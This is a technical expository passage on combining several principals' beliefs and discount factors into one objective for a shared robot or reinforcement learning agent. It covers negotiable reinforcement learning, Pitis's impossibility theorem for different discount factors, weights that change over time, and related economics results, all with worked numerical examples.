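The restricted condition can still lead to bad decisions when people agree on a probability for different reasons. Suppose the heating has failed because of the pump, the valve or the thermostat. Alice has ruled out the thermostat and Bob has ruled out the valve, and each thinks the two remaining causes are equally likely. Both therefore give the pump a probability of 1/2 and are indifferent between replacing it and a coin toss that gives them working heating if it lands heads. The restricted condition requires the household to be indifferent too. But if Alice and Bob shared what they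 know, they would know that the pump was at fault. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this criticism. It adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition also knows enough to pool their information, because the states that each person considers impossible show what that person has ruled out.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. Unanimous preference counts if a single belief would justify the choice for everyone, even if nobody holds that belief. They reason that tastes can't be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. If Alice thinks a plumber is 90% likely to fix the leak, Bob thinks 70%, and both would hire him at 60%, their agreement passes the test. The duel fails because no single belief would justify it for both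 duelists.

### A robot that settles bets

People who are deciding whether to share a machine will judge it by their own beliefs, right or wrong. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies what they would ask it to do. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0, whatever the cake's colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

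If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove that a robot can't follow this policy by looking at the cake and then maximising a sum of the utilities with fixed weights. Suppose the weights add up to 1. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Alice everything if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if her weight is below 1/3, and splits the cake if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, either Alice or Bob still expects at most 20.

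When the robot can randomise between policies, every Pareto optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, even though Alice and Bob use different probabilities. The sum is now

w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]

for some non-negative weights, where E_A is the expectation by Alice's probabilities and E_B the expectation by Bob's. Let h be a history, meaning everything the robot has observed and done before a given decision. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over all possible histories, of her probability for h times her expected utility given h. The same is true of Bob, so the objective equals

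sum over h of [w_A P_A(h) E_A(U_A | h) + w_B P_B(h) E_B(U_B | h)]

The robot's choice after one history doesn't affect the terms for the others, so the robot maximises the total by maximising the expression in brackets for each possible history. P_A(h) is the probability that Alice gave to the observations in h, given the robot's actions. If the robot chooses randomly, the probabilities of its choices multiply both terms equally, so we can leave them out. Since the expected utilities depend on what the robot will do later, we solve for its choices recursively, starting with the last decision and working backwards.

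The robot calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs. After history h, it weights person i's utility in proportion to w_i P_i(h), where w_i is the person's initial weight and P_i(h) is the probability the person assigned to h. Each new observation multiplies a person's weight by the probability that person gave it. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, but here it determines how much each person's utility counts. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

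### Two evenings of cake

If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice then has 0.9 of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake, as the bet requires.

A smaller disagreement takes longer to have an effect. Suppose the robot divides a new cake on each of two evenings. Alice thinks each cake has a 0.6 chance of being red, Bob thinks the chance is 0.4, and both treat the cakes' colours as independent.

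| Cakes seen so far | Alice: w_A P_A(h) | Bob: w_B P_B(h) | Alice's share of the weight | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Splits the cake |
| Red, red | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.69 | Gives it to Alice |
| Red, green | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | Splits the cake |

If both cakes are green, Bob gets the second one. Alice expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 from the second evening by her own probabilities, compared with 20 if the robot always split the cake. Bob also expects 20.4 by his.

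Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green cake divides it by 1.5. After 100 evenings, if 60 of the cakes are red, as Alice would expect, her weight would be about 3,300 times his.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent of this kind for a small simulated grid. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. By then the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's, since 0.8 to the eighth power is about 0.17. In the run where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal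 had considered that impossible, so his weight fell to zero and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues worry that a losing party might want to end the cooperation. They simulated the reward the second principal would expect at each point of the first run, and it dropped sharply once the agent turned away from her goal.

### What the parties know and report

Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He recognises that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't. Alice would then want to learn from him, and might accept a lower weight in return for the information. Pareto optimality also doesn't make the deal fair or acceptable. A policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto optimal, but Bob would do better to refuse it. In the public NeurIPS (2018) reviews of the paper by Desai and colleagues, one reviewer doubted that people would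 insist on Pareto optimality at all, since they often prefer a fairer result.

People can sometimes gain under this rule by misstating their beliefs, as the cake example shows. Another reviewer thought the rule would discourage this, because it favours whoever predicts well. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is really 90% sure of red, claims to be only 50% sure. After a red cake her share of the weight is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, so she still gets all of it. After a green cake her share is 0.25/0.70, or 0.36, which is enough to get her half. By her true beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly, while Bob expects only 18 by his. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that remain open.

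### Whose probabilities should the machine use?

Pitis objects that the bargain is bad for the group when the machine has better information than its principals. If the robot has reliable bakery records showing that half the cakes are red, then at that probability the original bet is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, while splitting the cake is worth 20 each. A robot that acts on Alice's and Bob's own beliefs still makes the bet. Pitis suggests using one set of probabilities for everyone, such as the machine's own, and working out what each person would prefer if they accepted those probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again, and with equal weights the robot splits the cake.

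A defender of Critch's approach can reply that the robot should show Alice and Bob the records before they agree on a policy. If they find the records convincing, their probabilities will converge and the weights will stay fixed without anyone imposing anything. If they don't, each will think a robot using the bakery's figures is worth 20 and a robot that bets is worth 27. If having their own robot is worth 25 to each of them, they will share only the one that bets. Critch's main concern is a much larger version of this choice, in which two nations fail to agree on a shared AI system, race to build rival ones, and neglect safety.

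But they agreed to the bet because of mistaken beliefs. According to the bakery's figures, both are wrong, and betting makes both worse off. Losing also affects decisions unrelated to the bet. Bob accepted the risk of losing most of his weight only because he thought that risk was small. If his weight becomes tiny because he misjudged the colour of cakes, his wishes will hardly count when the robot chooses between dinner and repairs, although his poor predictions are no reason to care less about his dinner.

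The case for using people's own beliefs is therefore strongest when they can refuse the machine, because each of them will agree to it only if it looks worthwhile to them. But many people affected by a machine never negotiate over it. A designer acting on their behalf doesn't need their agreement, so she has less reason to let the machine act on beliefs she knows to be false. She still needs good grounds for thinking that the machine's probabilities are better than theirs. Pitis asks whether a designer could impose a shared discount factor in the same way, but it is easier to correct a forecast with evidence than to correct impatience.

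## Different discount factors and the impossibility of a single reward

Alice and Bob can agree on every probability and still differ in how patient they are. Such differences are probably common even between partners. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites Canadian data suggesting that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than her husband, so the two have reason to value savings differently.

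Harsanyi's theorem still applies to such a couple, so the household's utility is a weighted sum of the two partners' utilities. The difficulty arises when a designer tries to turn that sum into a reward for the robot to maximise.

### Play today, work tomorrow

Pitis introduces the problem with an example of one agent that has two objectives, work and play. Each day the agent does one or the other. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9 (the same numbers as Bob's dinners and Alice's repairs). The agent adds the two values with equal weights. If it plays for n days and then works forever, play contributes 1 − 0.5^n and work contributes 3 × 0.9^n.

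| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

To find the best plan of all, we can compare the two activities one day at a time. If today is day 0, playing on day t adds 0.5 × 0.5^t to the total, and working adds 0.3 × 0.9^t. Play is the better choice only if

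(5/9)^t > 0.6

The left side is 1 today, 0.56 tomorrow and smaller on every later day, so the agent should play today and never again. No other plan has a total as high as 3.20.

Today the agent prefers starting work tomorrow to starting the day after, by 3.20 to 3.18. When tomorrow comes, however, it adds the values again with that day as day 0, and prefers one more day of play to starting work at once, by 3.20 to 3.00. The same thing happens every day after that, so the agent plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table. (Working today and playing ever after would be lower still, at 0.80.) Yet each postponement looks like a gain of 0.2 on the day the agent makes it. The agent would therefore pay almost 0.2 every morning to anyone who controlled its schedule, in return for permission to put off work.

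If play has half the weight of work, the agent works from the first day and never wants to change its mind, but its rankings of other plans still conflict from one day to the next. Suppose it compares two plans that start tomorrow: a day of play followed by endless work, and a lottery with a 0.05 chance of endless play and a 0.95 chance of endless work. Tomorrow the agent will prefer the first plan, which it will value at 0.25 + 2.7 = 2.95, to the lottery, which it will value at 0.025 + 2.85 = 2.875. Today it multiplies the play terms by a further 0.5 and the work terms by 0.9, which gives 2.555 for the first plan and 2.5775 for the lottery, so it prefers the lottery.

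### The theorem

Dynamic consistency, the agreement between today's and tomorrow's preferences about tomorrow's choices, rules out such reversals. If T(s,a) is the lottery over next states after action a in state s, the condition requires that, for any policies P and Q,

(s, a then P) is better than (s, a then Q) exactly when (T(s,a), P) is better than (T(s,a), Q)

Pitis's impossibility theorem assumes that each objective satisfies the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Under these assumptions, no aggregate satisfies all of the following conditions.

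- The expected utility axioms.
- Dynamic consistency.
- Pareto indifference.
- Unrestricted domain: there is an aggregate for every combination of preferences that the objectives might have.
- Sensitivity: for each objective, with the others held fixed, some change in its preferences changes the aggregate.

Pitis acknowledges that people have disputed some of these axioms, especially independence and dynamic consistency. But he points out that the standard model of reinforcement learning is more restrictive than the axioms. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of a Markovian reward automatically satisfies both independence and dynamic consistency.

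### The proof

Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows either P or Q. Let d_B be how much better P is than Q for Bob, judged from tomorrow, and let d_A be the same difference for Alice. Let D be the household's value today for "a then P" minus its value for "a then Q". We can calculate D in two ways.

If we apply Harsanyi's theorem first, D is the weighted sum of Bob's and Alice's differences today. Today's reward is the same under both policies, so it cancels, and each person's difference today is their difference tomorrow multiplied by their own discount factor:

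D = w_B g_B d_B + w_A g_A d_A

If we apply dynamic consistency first, the household has a recursion of its own, with its own reward and its own discount factor g. Its reward cancels too, so D is g times the household's difference tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, that difference is the weighted sum of Bob's and Alice's:

D = g (w_B d_B + w_A d_A)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

w_B (g_B − g) d_B + w_A (g_A − g) d_A = 0

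This has to hold for every pair of policies. If Bob is indifferent between two policies and Alice is not, then d_B is 0 and d_A isn't, so g = g_A unless Alice's weight is zero. Similarly, if only Alice is indifferent, then g = g_B unless Bob's weight is zero. So if both weights are nonzero, g_A and g_B must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they can differ.

The two comparisons that determined the household's weights supply both pairs. In one, the options differ by 1.2 for Alice and are equal for Bob. In the other, they differ by 0.4 for Bob and are equal for Alice. Judged from the evening before, the gap of 1.2 shrinks to 1.08 and the gap of 0.4 to 0.2. The household would have to multiply Alice's gap by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.5, but the state and action are the same in both cases, and the recursion has only one factor for each state and action.

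To construct such pairs in general, Pitis chooses preferences under which Bob and Alice rank three policies in opposite orders. He then mixes the top and bottom policies until either Bob or Alice is indifferent between the mixture and the middle policy.

The result doesn't depend on the weights as long as none is zero, so adjusting them doesn't help. Letting discount factors vary with the state and action doesn't help either, because the proof holds the state and action fixed. The result does depend on Alice and Bob discounting differently. If they discount equally at every step, adding their rewards is exact.

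### What each condition contributes

Pareto indifference and the expected utility axioms imply Harsanyi's weighted sum. The proof uses that sum twice, once for today and once for tomorrow. Using the same weights both times requires an unlisted assumption that preferences about the future from a given state don't depend on how the agent got there. Pitis identifies this as the step where the proof uses the Markov property. Letting the weights depend on history drops that assumption and so avoids the contradiction.

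Dynamic consistency gives the household a single discount factor for each state and action. The agent that procrastinates forever violates only dynamic consistency, since its preferences on any given day satisfy all the other conditions.

Unrestricted domain allows Alice and Bob to have different discount factors and values that vary separately. Suppose that tomorrow the robot must commit to one of two policies, endless cooking or endless repairs. Repairs are better for Alice by 3 and worse for Bob by 1, so with equal weights the household will prefer repairs by 2 tomorrow. Today, with discount factors of 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, it prefers them by 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.2. A household discount factor of 1.1 reconciles these numbers, although a factor above 1 is unusual. With a third policy available, no household factor reconciles all the preferences, which is why the theorem needs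 three policies.

Sensitivity is meant to exclude zero weights. If Bob's weight is zero, the equation for his discount factor becomes 0 = 0, and the household can consistently adopt Alice's preferences, including her factor of 0.9. Taken literally, though, the condition is too weak to exclude this. A robot that always obeys whichever spouse is more patient is sensitive to both, because either can change what it does by becoming more patient than the other. It also meets the other four conditions, because it always acts on one person's preferences. The proof needs the stronger condition that nobody's weight is zero in the case at hand. This gap matters little, since a designer who wants to combine two objectives is unlikely to accept a rule that always ignores one of them.

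### Why no single reward works

Any Markovian reward with a discount factor has a value function that obeys the recursion and represents dynamically consistent preferences. So when the objectives' discount factors differ, no Markovian reward on the original states and actions can represent the sum of their values.

The example of work and play shows this. Under a Markovian reward, the agent gains nothing from memory, and it faces the same state every day, so repeating the first action of an optimal plan forever is also optimal. The best plan by the original sum is worth 3.20 and starts with play. Any Markovian reward that makes this plan optimal therefore also makes endless play optimal, even though endless play is worth only 1.00.

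A designer might try to get around the problem by giving both rewards a common discount factor and adding them. Whatever the common factor is, the agent then compares 0.5 with 0.3 every day and plays forever. The method also violates Pareto indifference. With his own discount factor of 0.5, Bob is indifferent between a dinner only tonight and a dinner every evening starting tomorrow, since both plans are worth 0.5 to him. If the robot stays idle on evenings without a dinner, Alice is indifferent as well. But a household that uses a common factor of 0.9 values the first plan at 0.5 and the second at 4.5.

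Alternatively, she could keep the common factor and reduce the weight on play below 0.6, which would make the agent work forever. Working forever is worth 3.00 by the original sum. No policy without memory can do better, because playing with probability p every day is worth 3 − 2p. Requiring a Markovian reward therefore loses at least 0.2 out of 3.2 in this example, or about 6%. Pitis leaves open how large the loss is in general.

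### Earlier results in economics

The economists Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noted in the early 1960s how hard it is to find one constant discount rate for a society whose members have different rates. Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a social ranking can satisfy the Pareto principle, ignore the past and be consistent over time only if each person's utility is additive, and that the ranking must maximise a linear combination of those utilities. For the ranking also to be stationary, meaning that it doesn't change when all outcomes move later by the same amount, everybody must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber's *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (2011) reaches the same conclusion about stationarity in a model where people live for several periods.

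In Zuber's setting each person can have a separate stream of consumption, whereas Jackson and Yariv study groups that share at least some of their consumption, such as a couple with a joint budget. They require only that the group's utility function be smooth, respect unanimous preferences and be time-consistent, so it need not be a sum of the members' utilities. They prove that the group's discount factor must then equal that of some member. If the members all have different factors, the group must follow that member's preferences entirely, though which member is the dictator may vary from group to group. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version, states the same conclusion differently: every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial method of aggregating the utilities is time-inconsistent.

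It may seem that the household could simply use the average of Alice's and Bob's discount factors, 0.7. Suppose an extra unit of joint spending gives both of them one unit of utility. Consider a change that raises spending by 0.46 today, cuts it by 1.4 tomorrow and raises it by 1 the day after. Its value is

- for Bob, 0.46 − 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.01
- for Alice, 0.46 − 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.01
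- for the household, 0.46 − 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.49 × 1 = −0.03

Alice and Bob both want the change, but the household rejects it. The value of the change is a quadratic function of the discount factor, and a quadratic can be positive at 0.5 and 0.9 but negative in between. If the household used any other discount factor between Bob's and Alice's, there would be a similar change that both want and the household rejects. Jackson and Yariv base their proof on three-date changes of this kind.

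The conflict disappears if each option is a single payment on a single date. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, show that taking the geometric mean of the discount factors, about 0.67 for Alice and Bob, is then the only rule that satisfies a form of time consistency and several standard conditions, including a Pareto condition restricted to single payments. They note that extending the Pareto condition to whole streams would bring back Harsanyi's framework. A robot's actions usually have consequences on many dates, so this exception is of little use to its designer.

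Voting doesn't help either. In another of Jackson and Yariv's examples, three voters with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1 choose between a baseline and two changes to spending over three days. The table shows what each change is worth to each voter.

| Change in spending on the three days | Factor 0 | Factor 1/2 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

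A majority prefers the first change to no change, a different majority prefers the second change to the first, and a third majority prefers no change to the second, so the group's preferences are cyclic.

### Consistent people, inconsistent group

A group that does add utilities is inconsistent in a predictable way. If Alice and Bob get the same utility from joint spending, an equally weighted sum gives spending on day t a weight proportional to 0.5^t + 0.9^t. This weight falls by 30% between today and tomorrow, by 24% the day after, and by only 10% between days 10 and 11. Bob's term shrinks faster, so Alice's discount factor almost entirely determines how the household weights the distant future. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum is biased towards the present in this way if everyone gets the same utility from consumption and at least two people with different discount factors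 have positive weights. If the members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on day t is exactly 1/(1+t), the standard example of hyperbolic discounting. An observer who treated the group as one person would conclude that this person was inconsistent, even though every member is consistent.

Jackson and Yariv also compare their theorem with Mongin's result about groups whose members have different beliefs. Mathematically, days resemble states of the world, and discount factors resemble the probabilities that people assign to those states. But neither theorem follows from the other, and the proofs are quite different.

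Alcalá (2018) argues in *On the time consistency of collective preferences* that researchers often conflate three properties that the economist Yoram Halevy distinguished in 2015.

- Stationarity: today's ranking of two payments stays the same if both move later by the same number of days.
- Time invariance: tomorrow's ranking of payments one and two days ahead is the same as today's ranking of payments one and two days ahead, and likewise for other delays.
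- Time consistency: the ranking of payments on two fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The procrastinating agent applies the same sum every day, so its preferences are time-invariant. They aren't stationary, so they can't be time-consistent. The condition that Jackson and Yariv call time consistency requires stationarity, so to conclude from their theorem that a group will change its mind, we must also assume that the group applies the same standard at every date. In Pitis's theorem, the assumption that history doesn't matter has the same role. Alcalá shows that a group can give up stationarity and remain time-consistent if people's weights change over time.

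### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested whether people who choose on behalf of others show this bias towards the present. According to the 2011 version of the paper, sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, acted as planners, each making 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. Their choices affected other participants' earnings but not their own.

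Jackson and Yariv used tokens instead of real delays, partly because participants can borrow or save to get around a delay, and partly because participants might be inconsistent about their own money. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for three successive dates, and group members could exchange them for money at different rates. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. In the main sessions, the planners saw only the resulting payoffs. In additional sessions, they saw the tokens and exchange rates, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

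In one pair of choices, the planner had to pick between 105 tokens on one date and 160 tokens on the next. Two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents either way.

| Dates | Payoffs from 105 tokens on the earlier date | Payoffs from 160 tokens on the later date |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 105, 105, 80 (total 290) | 32, 144, 80 (total 256) |
| Second and third | 21, 95, 80 (total 196) | 6, 130, 80 (total 216) |

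A planner who maximises the total takes the earlier tokens in the first row and the later tokens in the second. More than a third of participants chose this way. Across all such pairs, 75% of the planners were biased towards the present, and only one of the sixty was consistent throughout. The others were biased towards the future or showed a mixture of inconsistencies. Just under a third of the planners behaved as if they cared only about the total payoff, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

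Since most planners saw amounts of money without dates, the experiment doesn't measure their impatience. It does show that ordinary ways of weighing one person's gain against another's produce a bias towards the present when the people affected have different discount factors. But the planners made both choices in a pair within one session, so the experiment tested stationarity, not whether planners would later abandon a plan they had made.

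### Agents with two discount factors

Much of the work on combining objectives in reinforcement learning avoids the problem by giving every objective the same discount factor. Pitis says researchers have done this without justification, and his examples include the papers on adding values by Laroche and colleagues and by Haarnoja and colleagues. The problem doesn't arise in language-model training that treats a whole response as one action.

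Some agents have objectives with different discount factors. Random network distillation, a 2018 method for video games in which points are rare, adds a second reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The agent learns one value estimate for points and another for novelty, each with its own discount factor, and adds the two. If the factor is 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty, points 100 steps away keep 90% of their value, but novelty at that distance keeps only 37%. The agent therefore gives that novelty, relative to points, about 0.4 times the weight it will give it 100 steps later. As a result, it may prefer to explore now and collect points later, then prefer to put off collecting points again when that time comes.

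An agent that adds its estimates with the same weights at every step keeps Harsanyi's sum but is dynamically inconsistent. This mistake differs from adding optimal values because it occurs even if each estimate is based on a correct prediction of what the agent will do. In the example of work and play, a policy without memory does the same thing tomorrow whatever the agent does today, so the two actions differ only in today's reward, which is 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work. A learning algorithm that follows the summed estimates will therefore settle on playing forever. Q-decomposition fails here for the same reason, because the proof that its subagents together learn the right values multiplies both estimates by the same discount factor, which is invalid when the factors differ.

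How much harm this does depends on the objectives. A bonus for novelty shrinks as the screens become familiar, so an agent that keeps putting off the points will eventually have no reason to explore. Such a bonus also depends on what the agent has seen before, so it isn't Markovian, and Pitis notes that many popular exploration methods use rewards of this kind. His theorem therefore describes these agents only approximately, over periods when the bonus hardly changes. Bob's dinners don't lose their appeal in the same way, and a robot that added his and Alice's values afresh every evening would never do the repairs.

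## Weights that change over time

The robot never gets round to the repairs because it resets Bob's and Alice's weights to their original values every evening. Pitis proposes that the household still maximise a weighted sum at every point, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but with weights that depend on what has happened so far.

### Multiplying each weight by its own discount factor

The derivation repeats the two calculations in the impossibility proof, but lets tomorrow's weights, v_B and v_A, differ from today's, w_B and w_A. As before, d_B and d_A are the differences in value between two policies for Bob and Alice, judged from tomorrow, and g_B, g_A and g are the discount factors of Bob, Alice and the household. By Harsanyi's theorem, the household's difference today is

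w_B g_B d_B + w_A g_A d_A

By dynamic consistency, it is also

g (v_B d_B + v_A d_A)

If d_B and d_A can vary separately, the two expressions agree for every pair of policies only if

g v_B = w_B g_B and g v_A = w_A g_A

When the weights had to stay the same, these equations required g to equal both g_A and g_B. Now that the weights can change, the equations have a solution for any discount factors. To get the new weights, we multiply each person's weight by that person's own discount factor and divide by g. Dividing both weights by the same number doesn't change any choice, so we can set g to 1 for now.

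In the example of work and play, both weights start at 1. After a day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working forever is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work, as planned. Each further day multiplies the ratio of play's weight to work's by 5/9, so the agent never wants to go back to playing.

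Pitis proves that, for any starting weights and any objectives that satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, the update produces aggregate preferences that meet all five conditions of the impossibility theorem. However, the aggregate has a separate ranking for each history, which compares only the ways of continuing from that history, so no single ranking covers every state.

When the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, although Pitis describes the agent as keeping track of past play. If the agent had worked on the first day by mistake, the weights would still be 0.5 and 0.9. A day of play would then count for 0.25 and a day of work for 0.27, so the agent would never play. Likewise, if a power cut stops the robot from cooking on the first evening, Bob loses the only dinner he was going to get.

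### One extra number for each objective

With changing weights, the household's reward is no longer Markovian on the original states, since the same dinner counts for less each evening. To make it Markovian again, the designer can add information to the state. Adding the whole history would be enough, but with two possible jobs there are more than a billion histories of thirty evenings. Pitis adds just one number y_i for each objective. It starts at 1, and after each action a in state s the agent updates it:

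new y_i = old y_i × g_i(s,a) / g(s,a)

The current weight of objective i is y_i times its starting weight. The reward is Markovian on the expanded states, so the agent needs no other memory.

Suppose the household's factor g is 0.9, the same as Alice's. Alice's number then stays at 1, and Bob's is multiplied by 5/9 each evening. A repair always earns a reward of 0.3, while a dinner earns 0.50 on the first evening, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. An ordinary learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9 can maximise this reward. The best plan is still worth 3.2.

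After t evenings Bob's number is (5/9)^t, so the robot can work it out by counting evenings. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz use such a counter to turn any sum of rewards with different constant discount factors into an ordinary discounted problem. Some of their applications involve no conflict between people, such as a factory whose costs fall at different rates.

A counter isn't enough if the discount factors depend on what the agent does. Suppose Bob's factor is 0.5 after an evening of cooking but 0.8 after an evening of repairs. With g set to 1, his number after two evenings could be 0.25, 0.40 or 0.64, depending on which jobs the robot did.

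The changing weights also repair Q-decomposition, the method in which a central arbitrator adds up the values that separate subagents have learned. Let Q_B and Q_A be Bob's and Alice's values for the arbitrator's next action, and r_B and r_A the rewards just received. The weighted targets add up to

w_B (r_B + g_B Q_B) + w_A (r_A + g_A Q_A) = (w_B r_B + w_A r_A) + g (v_B Q_B + v_A Q_A)

If the arbitrator chooses tomorrow's action using tomorrow's weights, that action maximises the last bracket. The right-hand side is then the Q-learning target for a single agent with discount factor g, as it was when the discount factors were equal. The subagents also need to observe the extra numbers, because the arbitrator's choices depend on them.

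### The household's own discount factor

The derivation doesn't determine g. It could be 1 or the highest individual factor. Another option is to scale the weights so that they always add up to 1, as Alcalá does in a model of a group that saves and consumes together. The group's discount factor is then the weighted average of its members' factors, and it changes as the weights do.

| | g always 1 | g always 0.9 | Weights add up to 1 |
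|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (Bob, Alice) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| After one evening | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.56, 1 | 0.36, 0.64 |
| After two evenings | 0.25, 0.81 | 0.31, 1 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| Household's factor on the first three evenings | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.81 |

In each row, the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's is the same in all three columns, so the robot does the same thing under each convention, and nobody could infer the household's discount factor by watching the robot. The factor matters only for comparisons between different histories, such as whether the household is better off with a flooded house tonight or a dry one ten evenings from now. Pitis considers this a normative question and leaves it open, warning researchers not to accept an answer just because it seems to work.

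### A hotel with two owners

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the policy that maximises a sum of values discounted at different rates. In its first example, two people, again called Alice and Bob, own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs them $1 million each that year, and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the value of each plan in millions of dollars.

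| Years of waiting before they invest | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| They never invest | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would rather invest at once and Bob would rather never invest. Because their weights change over time, the best plan is a compromise, which is to wait two years. Its total is 14.11 by the paper's own formula, though one of the paper's appendices gives 14.2. If they delay the investment by a year, Alice loses 2/3 and Bob gains 5/3. If the delay begins t years from now, Alice's loss is multiplied by (2/3)^t and Bob's gain by (1/3)^t. The net gain is therefore 1 for the first year of delay and 1/9 for the second, but the third year gives a net loss of 1/9. If the owners instead went back to equal weights every year, they would delay every year and end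 up with 13.50.

A policy without memory has to treat every year before the investment alike. If it is also deterministic, the owners invest at once or never, so they get at most 13.50. Randomising helps a little. If they invest with probability 1/4 each year, Alice's value V satisfies

V = 1/4 × 11 + 3/4 × (3 + 2/3 V)

so V is 10. The same calculation gives Bob 3.67, for a total of 13.67. Bahmani and colleagues report this total, but their text gives the probability of 1/4 to carrying on as before. That policy would be worth only 13.25. The best probability of investing is about 0.19, which yields 13.68, so randomising makes up less than a third of the gap between 13.50 and 14.11.

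### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

A designer might accept this loss in return for a simpler policy. But Bahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total, even with two principals who always receive the same rewards. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of puzzles and planning problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

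The proof starts from one of those puzzles, 3-SAT, which consists of a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause contains at least one true entry. Bahmani and colleagues turn the puzzle into a decision process with a state for each possible entry, such as "x" or "not x". In each of these states the agent can either save, which gives both principals a reward of −1 now and +1 at every later step, or spend, which does the reverse.

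The principals' discount factors are 0.54 and 0.4. If the agent reaches an entry after two steps, saving is worth 0.051 to the more patient principal and −0.053 to the other, so spending is slightly better in total. If it takes three steps, the values are 0.027 and −0.021, so saving is better.

The process begins by drawing a variable or a clause at random. After a variable, the agent chooses either the variable or its negation and reaches that entry after two steps. After a clause, it chooses one of the clause's three entries and reaches it after three steps. An agent with a step counter can spend after two steps and save after three, whichever entry it is in. Without a counter, the agent must either always save or always spend at a given entry. To match the agent with the counter, it needs at least one spending entry for each variable and at least one saving entry in each clause. If we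 call the saving entries true, these are exactly the requirements of 3-SAT, so a fast way to find the best memoryless policy would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### An algorithm with a counter

If the agent may count steps, an efficient algorithm exists. Bahmani and colleagues first find the policy that is best for the most patient principal alone, breaking ties in favour of the next most patient, and so on. In the hotel example, this policy is to invest at once.

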